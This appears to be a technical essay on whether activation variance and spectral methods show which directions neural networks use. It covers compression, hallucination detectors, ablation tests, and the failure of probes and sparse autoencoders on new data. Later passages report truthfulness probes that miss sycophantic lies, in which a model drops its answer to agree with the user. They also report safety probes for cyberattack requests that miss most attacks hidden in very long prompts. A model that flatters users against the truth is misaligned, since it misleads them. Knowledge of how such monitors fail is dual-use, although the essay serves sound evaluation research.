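The cutoff also appears to be too low. Dewage and colleagues estimate σ² as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter. For a square matrix, the usual edge formula then gives a cutoff of twice the median squared singular value. In a matrix of pure noise, the squared singular values reach about 6.1 times their median, so roughly 31% of them would count as outliers. That is nearly 1,300 outliers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, while LLaMA-2's query matrices averaged 1,519. The experiment is therefore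 better evidence that the largest third of the singular values matters than that the Marchenko–Pastur edge separates signal from noise.

Another deletion experiment suggests that the bulk matters to performance. In Llama 3 8B, each matrix that produces attention's value vectors has 1,024 singular values. When Dewage and colleagues deleted about 219 bulk values from each matrix, the model's MMLU score fell from 66.0% to 25.4%. They conclude that the bulk, like the outliers, contains learned structure.

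RMT-KD can still be a good compression method even if it works for reasons other than the ones its inventors give. The results support the claim that these three networks were much wider than their tasks required, and that keeping the directions with the most variance and retraining was enough to preserve accuracy. That may be all someone needs if they only want a smaller classifier. But the results don't show that the deleted directions were unused beforehand, since retraining can rebuild what the projection removed.

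### Thirty vectors in thousands of dimensions

EigenTrack uses the law under much more extreme conditions. LLaMA-7B has 32 blocks and 4,096 coordinates per activation, so concatenating the activations from every fourth block gives vectors with 32,768 coordinates. A window of 30 vectors then has γ ≈ 1,092, and 99.9% of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. For pure noise with σ² = 1, the other 30 lie between about 1,027 and 1,159. They are nearly equal because random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular and have almost the same length.

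The activations of neighbouring tokens in real text are far from perpendicular. If every pair of vectors in the window has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the largest eigenvalue accounts for 52% of the total and each of the others for about 1.7%, compared with 3.3% each in pure noise. The distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law therefore mostly measures how similar the last 30 activations are. It can't separate signal directions from noise directions in any detail, because a single direction would need an excess variance of more than 33σ² to produce an outlier.

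The thesis also reports that shorter windows gave higher AUROC, even though longer windows give better estimates of a covariance matrix. This result is easier to explain if the detector responds to quick changes in similarity between tokens than if it works by estimating a noise bulk.

The proposed link between hallucination and noise is also inconsistent. In the thesis's plots, hallucinated answers have higher entropy and lie closer to the law, as the hypothesis predicts, but the sum of their five largest eigenvalues is also higher. Both can happen if the activations have larger norms, because the sum is not divided by the total variance. Elsewhere the thesis associates hallucination with new low-rank structure, the opposite of a collapse into noise.

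*Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports a different pattern in the spectra of attention maps. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the eigenvalues were spaced like those of a random matrix, where neighbouring values are rarely close together. When it hallucinated, they were spaced more like independent random points. This result does not refute EigenTrack, because it concerns a different matrix and statistic, but it shows that a noise-like spectrum is not a consistent sign of error.

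A classifier can work without such a connection as long as its descriptors differ between the two kinds of answer, and the similarity of recent activations may well differ. The thesis lists distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law among its most informative descriptors, which is compatible with this explanation. A researcher could test whether the law itself contributes anything by replacing its density with a flat spectrum of 30 equal eigenvalues and retraining the classifier. If the AUROC stayed the same, the random matrix baseline would be unnecessary.

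### What the detector may be detecting

The scores may reflect how the group induced hallucinations. Most hallucinated answers probably followed a swapped question, so a detector could do well by recognising that the question did not fit the passage. Such a detector would miss cases where a model misread a passage containing the answer. Comparing invented answers with honest refusals on swapped questions alone would prevent the detector from relying on this mismatch.

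Answer length is another possible shortcut. If the window holds only generated tokens, a 12-token answer has at most 12 nonzero eigenvalues, which affects almost every descriptor. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that the average length of several sampled answers matched or outperformed EigenScore, the measure behind INSIDE, on multiple datasets. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, for one model on one dataset, the hallucination rate rose from 27% among the shortest fifth of responses to 85% among the longest fifth. It also concludes that length does not explain the performance of every detector, so the shortcut has to be tested for case by case.

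*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) shows how to run that test. It divides answers into four groups by length and computes its detector's AUROC in each group, obtaining 0.955 to 0.980. The thesis has no such breakdown for EigenTrack, but it does show that the AUROC rises most between 8 and 16 generated tokens and levels off after about 32, so the detector does not need all of a long answer. It could still recognize short answers because they end early.

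EigenTrack's second test treats WebQuestions, a set of everyday factual questions, as familiar input and EurLex, a collection of European Union legal text, as unfamiliar input. On LLaMA-7B, EigenTrack scored 0.924, compared with 0.921 for ODIN and 0.920 for a cosine distance between activations. EigenTrack's classifier trained on both kinds of input, while the other two methods did not train on any unfamiliar examples.

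The thesis states that EurLex lies outside the models' training data but gives no evidence for this. EU legislation is freely available on the web, so the models may have been trained on much of it. Even if not, the two datasets differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and subject, and a classifier trained on both could learn any of these differences. A program that only counted words like "regulation" and "pursuant" would probably separate them too. The result supports the claim that spectra differ between everyday questions and legal prose.

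A researcher could test for unfamiliarity itself by comparing laws published before a model's training cutoff with laws published after it, which keeps the genre fixed. A detector that only recognizes legal prose would score about 0.5 on that comparison. The researcher could also train the classifier on WebQuestions and EurLex, then test it on medical or technical questions that are unfamiliar to the model.

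## Why a direction's variance does not show whether the network uses it

RMT-KD and EigenTrack both assume that a network depends on its high-variance directions. A covariance matrix can't show whether this is true, because it measures only how much the activations vary in each direction. The effect of that variation depends on the weights of later layers, which aren't used to compute the matrix.

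Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated directions. The activations have a variance of 100 along direction a and 0.01 along direction b, and the network's output is

y = 0·a + 30·b.

Direction a has a variance of 100 and direction b has a variance of 0.01, so a holds 99.99% of the variance, and PCA would keep it and drop b. But the output weights a by 0 and b by 30, which gives it a variance of 0² × 100 + 30² × 0.01 = 9. All of that variance comes from b, so fixing a at its mean changes no output. Fixing b at its mean makes every output the same.

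For a network that is roughly linear around its typical activations, the same calculation gives

Var(y) ≈ Σ λⱼ (g·vⱼ)²,

where vⱼ is the j-th eigenvector and g is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate. Each direction contributes its variance multiplied by the square of the output's sensitivity to it. The spectrum supplies only the variance.

A neuron's variance can also rise while the network's sensitivity to it falls, with no change in the network's outputs. In a ReLU network, multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same but makes the neuron's variance 100 times as large. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have very different spectra, so no rule based on eigenvalues alone can reliably rank directions by use.

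### Two features, learned equally well

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built networks in which they knew in advance how each feature would be used. They trained a small network to produce two outputs from 32 binary inputs. The easy output was the value of one input, and the hard output was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and the two features had the same role, since each determined one output.

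In the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature nevertheless accounted for far more of the variance. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components instead, accuracy held up better on the hard feature than on the easy one. Training on additional easy features pushed the hard one further down the spectrum.

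An intervention confirmed that the network used both features. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without it, and added multiples of this difference to the activations. They could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test item without affecting the other answer, except when they made extremely large changes to the hard feature. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, as expected from the product of variance and sensitivity, because an output layer needs larger weights to get an equally confident answer from a smaller signal.

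Like easy features, features that were common in the training data or that a transformer had to report early in its output tended to take up more variance. But in residual networks trained on images of single objects, shape took up the most variance, even though colour was easier to learn.

The directions with the most variance can also be ones the network uses. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. They projected the activations onto the top principal components, set the rest to zero and ran the remaining layers. A relatively small number of components recovered most of the accuracy in predicting binding energy. Only two integers described each nucleus, so the networks may have had little irrelevant variation to represent. The evidence that they used these components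 came from the projection test, because networks that did not use them could have had the same spectrum.

### Variance that normalisation removes

In language models, a few tokens with massive activations can account for much of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of variance along the top component at each layer of Pythia-160M, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles. This share was 5% at the embedding, about 93% in the middle layers and 64% after the last layer. The final normalisation, which rescales each token's activation just before the output layer, reduced it to 6%.

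In three untrained copies, the share of variance never exceeded about 5%, so training produced this direction. But its share of the variance at the last layer greatly overstates its share of what the output layer receives. The direction may have other uses, since removing the massive activation in Llama 3 8B also eliminated the model's attention sinks.

Massive activations may also explain why GPT-2 predicted so badly when Salfati kept only its top eight directions. Perplexity was still 524 with 64 directions (about 99% of the variance) and 145 with 256 (about 99.9%), compared with 47 for the full model. Perplexity depends mainly on ordinary tokens. If a few massive activations supply most of the variance, the top directions can reconstruct the tokens with those activations well and still lose most of the differences between ordinary ones.

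Salfati instead argues that importance, which he defines as variance times sensitivity, is spread broadly because, he reports, sensitivity is about uniform across GPT-2's 768 directions. This doesn't follow, because uniform sensitivity would make importance exactly as concentrated as variance, and the eight highest-variance directions would be the best eight to keep. He measured sensitivity with small perturbations, each 1% of the activation's length, which may not predict the effect of deleting 760 directions at once.

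Salfati also compared the top 128 principal directions at one layer of Mistral 7B with the 128 directions that best predict the last block's output. The two sets overlapped by 4%. If overlap means the average squared projection, two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by 128/4,096, or about 3%. The high-variance directions were therefore about as predictive as randomly chosen ones, not less.

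### Small singular values in the weights

A weight matrix can transmit a large signal along a direction where its singular value is small. If the activations have variance 10,000 along an input direction with singular value 0.1, the output variance from that direction is 10,000 × 0.1² = 100. A direction with variance 1 and singular value 1 produces an output variance of only 1.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared weights with activations in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. For each weight matrix, they computed the covariance of the activations entering it and found the eigenvector closest to each of the matrix's input directions. In a feed-forward matrix of BERT, directions at both ends of the singular value spectrum had cosines above 0.5 with their closest eigenvectors, compared with about 0.12 expected for random directions in 768 dimensions.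 The agreement was much weaker for directions inside the Marchenko–Pastur bulk.

They then sorted the singular values of Pythia's matrices by size, split them into ten equal groups, and deleted one group at a time from every matrix of a given type. Deleting the largest tenth always raised perplexity considerably. In the query, key and value matrices of attention, perplexity rose steadily less as the deleted singular values got smaller. In the feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting groups from the middle did.

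This is good evidence that a singular value's size does not determine its importance, but it doesn't show that low-variance activations matter. The comparison uses the closest eigenvector regardless of its eigenvalue, so the small singular values may act on high-variance directions, as in the example above.

The timing of the deletion mattered too. When Staats and colleagues removed BERT's smallest singular values before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy was within the normal variation between runs, but it fell sharply when they removed the values after fine-tuning. The network could therefore do without these values as long as it could adapt to their loss.

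Another of their experiments shows that a network can depend on directions that look exactly like noise. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, keeping the first two layers of one at their random initial weights. The ordinary classifier reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. After they removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers, the ordinary classifier still scored 50%, while the other fell to random guessing. Its frozen layers had a pure Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, but the trained layers after them relied on the details of those layers.

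### Concept directions and the output matrix

*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), a study of 17 language models, reports that directions for concepts tend to lie away from the top of the unembedding matrix's spectrum. The unembedding matrix converts a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the spectrum is that of Σ, the average of γγᵀ over the matrix's token vectors γ. If the final activation changes by δ, the average squared change in the token scores is δᵀΣδ. A small eigenvalue of Σ therefore means that a direction has little immediate effect on the scores. Activations may still vary widely along that direction, so the finding does not show that useful directions have low variance.

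The concepts were 27 contrasts such as male–female and country–capital. For each one, Acharya and colleagues computed a concept vector by averaging the differences between the final-layer activations of paired words. They then added eigenvectors, starting from the largest eigenvalue, until these covered half of the concept vector's squared length. On average, the eigenvectors needed accounted for 92.6% of the sum of the eigenvalues, compared with 75.8% for a random vector. The percentage was clearly higher for concept vectors than for random ones in 14 models, about the same in two Llama models, and lower in OLMoE. Checks with sparse autoencoders and linear classifiers, which do not subtract paired words, showed the same tendency.

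Acharya and colleagues originally set out to carry a concept's direction from one language to another by rotating one space onto the other. They tested whether it helped to rescale both spaces with Σ first. To check whether the eigenvectors of Σ mattered, they used a matched-spectrum randomisation test, which replaced Σ with false versions that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Across 68 combinations of models and language pairs, the real matrix beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time and the false ones did so 51.0% of the time, with a p-value of 0.95 for the difference. The eigenvectors evidently made no measurable contribution to the transfer, and rescaling hardly helped with either kind of matrix.

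The result neither supports nor undermines the finding about concepts. But researchers can use the same design in other experiments, keeping the eigenvalues and randomising the eigenvectors to test whether an effect depends on particular directions or only on the shape of the spectrum.

Acharya and colleagues also split each concept vector into parts and added each part to the activations separately. In Gemma 2 2B, at one strength, the part in the top tenth of the spectrum raised perplexity by 4.8% and the part in the bottom tenth raised it by 1.8%. Llama models showed the same pattern, but Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 3B did not. This is some evidence that, in some models, concepts can be changed with less disruption along directions of small eigenvalue. To connect this to activation variance, someone would have to repeat the analysis with the covariance of the activations.

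### Projections chosen by gradient

A researcher can rank directions by sensitivity instead of variance. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) computes the gradient of the prediction error with respect to a middle layer's activation for many short texts, and takes the top 128 eigenvectors of the gradients' uncentred covariance matrix. It then replaces the activation with either its projection onto those 128 directions or the activation with that projection removed, and runs the remaining layers. The table gives the median KL divergence from the original predictions, in nats, where 0 means no change.

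| Model | Dimensions | Keep only the 128 | Delete the 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 2.97 | 5.85 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 3.05 | 0.006 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 5.29 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | 10.54 | 0.201 |

In the three newer models, deleting the supposedly most sensitive directions barely changed the predictions. This doesn't show that sensitivity is irrelevant, because the interventions in the two columns remove very different numbers of directions. For Mistral 7B, one removes 128 and the other removes 3,968.

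Sampling noise is a further problem for the largest models. Bell used 200 texts for Mistral 7B, and the top 128 directions accounted for 99% of the squared gradients in that sample. On another 200 texts, the same directions accounted for only 6.7%, about twice the 3.1% expected of random directions, so deleting them was not much different from deleting 128 directions at random.

The test on GPT-2 Small is fairer because it uses 2,000 texts for 768 dimensions and includes a random subspace of the same size as a control. Keeping 128 random directions gave a divergence of 6.34, compared with 2.97 for 128 directions chosen by gradient. The gradient-based choice was also better with 32, 64 and 256 directions. So sensitivity is informative when researchers estimate it well, but a direction with a steep gradient can still matter little if activations hardly vary along it.

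### Features of the activations or of the model

Some interpretability researchers argue more broadly that analysing activations alone finds features of the activations, which need not be features of the model. This objection applies to sparse autoencoders as well as PCA, since both describe the distribution of activations without using information about what later layers compute from them.

A network can compute |x| by adding the outputs of two neurons, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). If x is a standard Gaussian, the covariance matrix of the two neurons has eigenvalues 0.50 and 0.18. The top eigenvector, (1, −1)/√2, accounts for 73% of the variance, and the projection onto it is proportional to x. The projection onto the other eigenvector, (1, 1)/√2, is proportional to |x|. Setting the top component to its mean leaves every output unchanged. The output therefore depends only on the second direction,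 although PCA ranks it lower.

The output's gradient is (1, 1) for every input, so the matrix of averaged gradient products has one nonzero eigenvalue. Its eigenvector, (1, 1)/√2, is the direction the network uses.

Activations can also inherit a pattern from the data that the network never uses. Suppose two inputs lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats them as unrelated. The activations will lie on a transformed version of that curve, and a researcher might study it at length without learning anything about the network's computation.

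A third difficulty is that a sparse autoencoder can divide features differently from the way the network uses them. For example, a layer may represent red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, while later layers read colour and shape separately. Sparse autoencoders are trained to describe activations with few active features, so training will favour one feature for "red square" over two features for "red" and "square".

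A layer's activations are still a sensible place to start, because they contain the information that later layers have to work with. A feature such as "red square" can be useful to a person even if the network divides the information differently, because the person can work out the feature's effects by following it through later layers. Barez and colleagues note that PCA outperforms sparse autoencoders in some tests of where a model stores information, though it generally does worse than simple supervised methods. Researchers can also test a proposed feature by changing it and observing the output.

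Another reply is to include the effect on later layers in the analysis. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) proposes a set of directions chosen partly to account for this effect. In a manual comparison over five training runs, about 14 features of the PCA basis in a middle layer appeared irrelevant to later computation, compared with three in the new basis. Defenders of the original argument answer that such methods support it, because they no longer rely on activations alone. These methods also do not solve the colour and shape problem, since "red square" does affect the output.

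The argument shows that structure in the activations is not sufficient evidence that the network uses it. Researchers still have to measure how often such structure goes unused in each network.

### What each test can establish

The most direct test is ablation. To ablate a direction v, a researcher sets every activation's component along it to the average:

x → x − (v·(x − μ))v

If ablating a direction changes the output, the remaining layers respond to that component. If the output doesn't change, the network may still use the direction but also hold the same information elsewhere. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" whenever b₁ + b₂ is positive, and b₁ and b₂ are always equal and average zero. Ablating either one halves the sum but never changes its sign, while ablating both makes the sum always zero, so the classifier never answers "dog". Measuring probabilities as well as accuracy, and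 ablating groups of directions, makes such cases easier to detect. Ablation can also produce combinations of values that never occur naturally, which may itself change the output.

Gradient-weighted covariance scores directions without large interventions. If M is the average of ggᵀ over many inputs, where g is the gradient, direction vⱼ gets the score λⱼ·vⱼᵀMvⱼ, its variance times its average squared sensitivity. In the |x| example the scores are 0 and 0.36, the second of which equals the output's full variance. The method can rank thousands of directions with little computation, but it measures only the effects of small changes. A component that holds a switch firmly in one position has a gradient near zero, even if removing it would flip the switch. M also needs enough samples, as Bell's results with 200 texts show.

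Neither test shows whether an effect is large for a direction of that variance. Ablating a direction changes the activations by an average squared length of λ, the direction's variance, so ablating a high-variance direction disturbs them more. The effect should therefore be compared with that of ablating random directions of equal variance. For a direction far down the spectrum, a researcher can create these by randomly mixing its neighbours. The top direction has to be compared with a group of weaker directions whose combined variance matches its own, a control that RMT-KD lacks.

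Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pushed GPT-2's activations along various directions, at about 2 million tokens, and measured the change in the predictions. For their baseline directions, they took the difference between pairs of random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. Pushes along these directions changed the predictions more than equally long pushes in completely random directions. At the layer they tested, the network was therefore more sensitive on average along high-variance directions, so variance is a partial guide to which directions the network uses.

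The better baseline also changed the assessment of sparse autoencoders. Earlier work found that replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction did far more damage than a random change of the same size, and called this pathological. With the matched baseline, most of the difference disappeared at the layer that Lee and Heimersheim studied most closely. Individual autoencoder features always had more effect than completely random directions, but only some kinds had more effect than matched ones. Features from autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions had no more effect than features from ordinary autoencoders, so such training does not guarantee more influential directions.

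| Test | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removing this component changes the output | Duplicated information, and side effects of unnatural activations |
| Gradient-weighted covariance | Small, typical variation along this direction affects the output | Switches, thresholds and other effects of large changes |
| Random directions of equal variance | The effect is larger or smaller than variance alone would predict | What the direction represents |

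In the dogs and wolves example, brightness accounted for 40% of the variance, and removing it left accuracy unchanged. If removing random groups of directions with the same total variance cut accuracy to 70%, brightness would matter much less than its variance suggests. The muzzle direction would matter much more than its variance suggests if removing it cut accuracy sharply but removing random directions with equally little variance did not change accuracy.

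## When conclusions from one set of inputs fail on another

In the dogs and wolves example, all the photographs were taken at midday or dusk. Suppose the layer has 512 dimensions and its activations on these photographs have a total variance of 1,000. The researcher keeps the top 50 principal components, which account for 990 of that variance, and dismisses the other 462 directions as noise because they account for only 10. If someone else then runs the network on photographs taken in winter, they can't tell from the original spectrum whether the 50 components still describe the activations well.

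### What a discarded direction costs on new inputs

Let P be the matrix that projects onto the kept directions, and m the mean activation on the old inputs. The simplified description replaces an activation x with m + P(x − m), so it loses (I − P)(x − m). If the new inputs have mean activation μ_new and covariance Σ_new, the difference from the old mean splits into two parts:

x − m = (x − μ_new) + (μ_new − m)

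As in the mixture formula, the cross terms average to zero, and the mean squared error is

tr((I − P)Σ_new) + ‖(I − P)(μ_new − m)‖²,

where tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the variance of the new activations in the discarded directions. The second is the squared distance that the mean has moved along those directions. On the old inputs the second term is zero and the first is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, which is 10 here. The old spectrum does not limit either term on new inputs, because Σ_new and μ_new depend on activations that the researcher never recorded.

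Suppose snow moves an activation by 31.6 along one discarded direction, w, and nothing else changes the activation along w. Snow appears in one old photograph in 1,000, so the variance along w is 0.001 × 0.999 × 31.6², or about 1, which is 0.1% of the total. In the winter photographs snow appears half the time, so the variance along w is 0.25 × 31.6², or about 250. If the variance along the other directions stays the same, that is 20% of the new total. The mean also moves by 15.8 along w, which adds 249 to the mean squared error and brings the total increase to 498, from 10 to 508. A new PCA on the winter photographs would show the increase in variance but not the shift in the mean, because PCA subtracts the mean first.

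Collecting more of the old photographs would not help, because even an accurate estimate of the variance along w from two million of them would be close to 1, not 250. Ablating w on the old photographs might not reveal the problem either. Even if removing w made the network misclassify every snowy photograph, accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

A researcher who knows how the two sets of inputs are related can bound the error on the new set. If no kind of input is more than r times as common in the new set as in the old, the new error is at most r times the old one, because every input contributes a nonnegative amount. Snowy photographs are 500 times as common in winter, so the limit is 5,000, well above the actual 508. If the old set had contained no snowy photographs, there would be no finite limit.

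### Simplified models of bracket matching

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of failure in small transformers. The first task was to predict the closing brackets in balanced strings such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. In the trained two-layer models, the first layer appeared to calculate the nesting depth at each position, and the second used it to find the matching bracket.

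An attention layer gives each position two vectors, a query and a key, and a position attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- They projected the queries and keys, which have 32 dimensions, onto their top singular vectors, a method closely related to PCA.
- They replaced each query and key with the nearest of a small number of cluster centres.
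- They left the vectors alone but gave all the attention to the best-matching position, which they call one-hot attention.

The first two methods used 1,000 training sentences to find the directions or clusters, while the third used no data. There were four test sets of 20,000 sentences each. One reused patterns of opening and closing brackets from training with different bracket types, one had new short patterns, one had new long patterns, and one had deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues scored only closing brackets at least ten positions from their opening brackets. The original models were perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

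Four of the 32 dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the original model's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost all correct. Clustering produced a similar gap. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at depths of 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

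One-hot attention would have led a researcher to the opposite mistake, overestimating the original model. It matched the original closely on every set except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. In some of those sentences the original gave the correct bracket the most attention but gave other brackets enough to make its answer wrong, and one-hot attention removed this interference.

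The simplified queries and keys kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost some of the finer differences between depths. Plots of the deeper sentences suggest that the model may use extra directions for unfamiliar depths. A projection fitted to shallower sentences would miss these directions, as in the snow example. Alternatively, the discarded directions might vary no more than before, while the new sentences require finer distinctions. The error formula would then give the same value even though the predictions got worse. Measuring the discarded variance on each test set would help distinguish these explanations, as would refitting the projection with some deeper sentences included. Friedman and colleagues suggest that refitting might close some of the gaps but could still lose features with little variance.

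### The same test on computer code

For a more realistic task, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in about 202,000 Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. They reduced the queries and keys of one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The prediction stayed the same consistently more often on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.005), though the test compared only three trained models.

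The gap between Java and the other languages was small for spaces and Java keywords, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. In the most extreme case, reducing one attention head from 64 dimensions to 16 left 75% of the predictions for repeated names unchanged in Java but only 61% in the other languages. This appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Copying an unfamiliar name exactly may depend on directions that matter less when the surrounding code is familiar.

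Some changes in the inputs caused no gap. Simplified models did as well on deeply nested Java as on ordinary Java, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. In another test, models translated commands such as "turn thrice" into actions. The projection worked equally well on new combinations with the verb "jump" but slightly worse on longer commands. Whether a simplification transfers therefore depends on what changes and what the model must predict. The models were small, and simplifying several heads at once might produce larger gaps.

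### Probes for truth and lies

Tests on larger models often use probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. A linear probe learns a direction w and scores each activation x by wᵀx. Like PCA, a probe can fail on new data because the variance lies along different directions. Because it is trained on labels, it can also fail because it learned a feature that matched the labels only in the training data.

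In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They then tested the probes on three other datasets, covering science, common sense and fact checking. For comparison, they trained probes on three of the four datasets and tested them on the remaining one. The table gives AUROC scores for some of the models.

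| Model | Tested on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA probe on other datasets | Probe trained on several datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Training on several datasets helped all five instruction-tuned models but hardly helped the three GPT-2 models. Since the GPT-2 models were also smaller, the experiment can't separate the effects of size and instruction tuning.

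On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, worse than guessing. A score of 0.18 means that the probe's outputs were related to the right answers, but in reverse. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the information was present, but in a direction nearly perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction (absolute cosine 0.08).

An ordinary cosine can hide such a relationship because it treats all directions equally, however little the activations vary along them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight it by the covariance Σ of the test data:

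w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Reading the formula as a correlation makes this result less surprising, since a probe whose scores closely follow those of a good probe will also be good. The formula is of limited use for predicting failures in advance, because w_B comes from a probe trained on labeled data from the new dataset.

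Ying and colleagues trained their own probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as scientific facts, logical inferences or events in fiction, worked well on the other four. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, though the definition of a lie there is debatable because it included true statements. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the datasets shared a direction that probes trained on a single dataset had not captured.

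Later training can also change the directions. Probes for the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the same model and 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that passes a transfer test therefore needs retesting after the model is trained further.

### When probes transfer, and why

Some probes transfer very well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines published probes that had learned to recognise true statements about cities, including negated ones. They were 96% accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations in one Llama 2 model and 99% in a larger one. A control classifier trained on the same city statements, but given only the wording, scored 50%, so the probes must have picked up something beyond phrasing.

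*Rift* (2026) reports that a lie-detection probe transferred perfectly between geography, science and history in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have learned that template, as the paper acknowledges. A wording-only control would have been useful there too.

Probes tend to transfer better between similar datasets, but they can fail even then. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes for a model's confidence worked reasonably well on new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently when the domain changed, for example from factual questions to mathematics. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for language learners' proficiency failed on other collections of learners' writing, even though the task was the same.

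A probe can fail when only the length of its inputs changes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of these requests in short prompts but 99.1% in very long ones. The long prompts contained around 900,000 tokens, so a request of 1,000 tokens made up only about 0.1% of the tokens averaged.

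The way the probe combined its scores was a bigger problem than the direction it learned. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe the same way but used the highest moving average of its scores, it missed 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. A more elaborate probe that combined attention with short windows missed 3.0% and flagged 1.2%. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

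In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), variance was a poor guide to which directions would transfer from one model to another, just as it is a poor guide to which directions a network uses. The paper tested whether probes transfer better without low-variance directions, which could contain accidental details of the training set. Projecting probes onto the leading directions raised the score by 0.066 on TruthfulQA but lowered it by 0.091 on a safety test and by 0.121 on mathematics. The share of a probe's weight in those directions did not predict success on four core tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.01.

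### Sparse autoencoders on other datasets

Features found with sparse autoencoders can also fail on new inputs. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, 2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable from the text provided. On the dataset used for the search, the best single features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. Both also did well on equations with missing variables. Some features did better than the probe on questions about celebrities, but the features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions.

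In an earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found features that worked on the other datasets, but the original search had not selected them. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original dataset, but did no better than the best single feature on the others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also compared probes built from autoencoder features with ordinary logistic regression on the activations, using eight tasks with altered test inputs, such as a different language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression generally transferred better.

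The inputs used to train an autoencoder also affect which features it can represent. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examined the direction associated with refusing harmful requests in a small Qwen chat model. An autoencoder trained on the model's activations from web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few features, but one trained on the same model's activations from conversations did better.

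Comparing sparse autoencoders trained on different data requires a baseline, because autoencoders can differ even when trained on the same data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that, for one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with different random starting weights shared only 30% of their features. A low overlap between autoencoders trained on web text and on conversations would therefore be weak evidence that the training data caused the difference.

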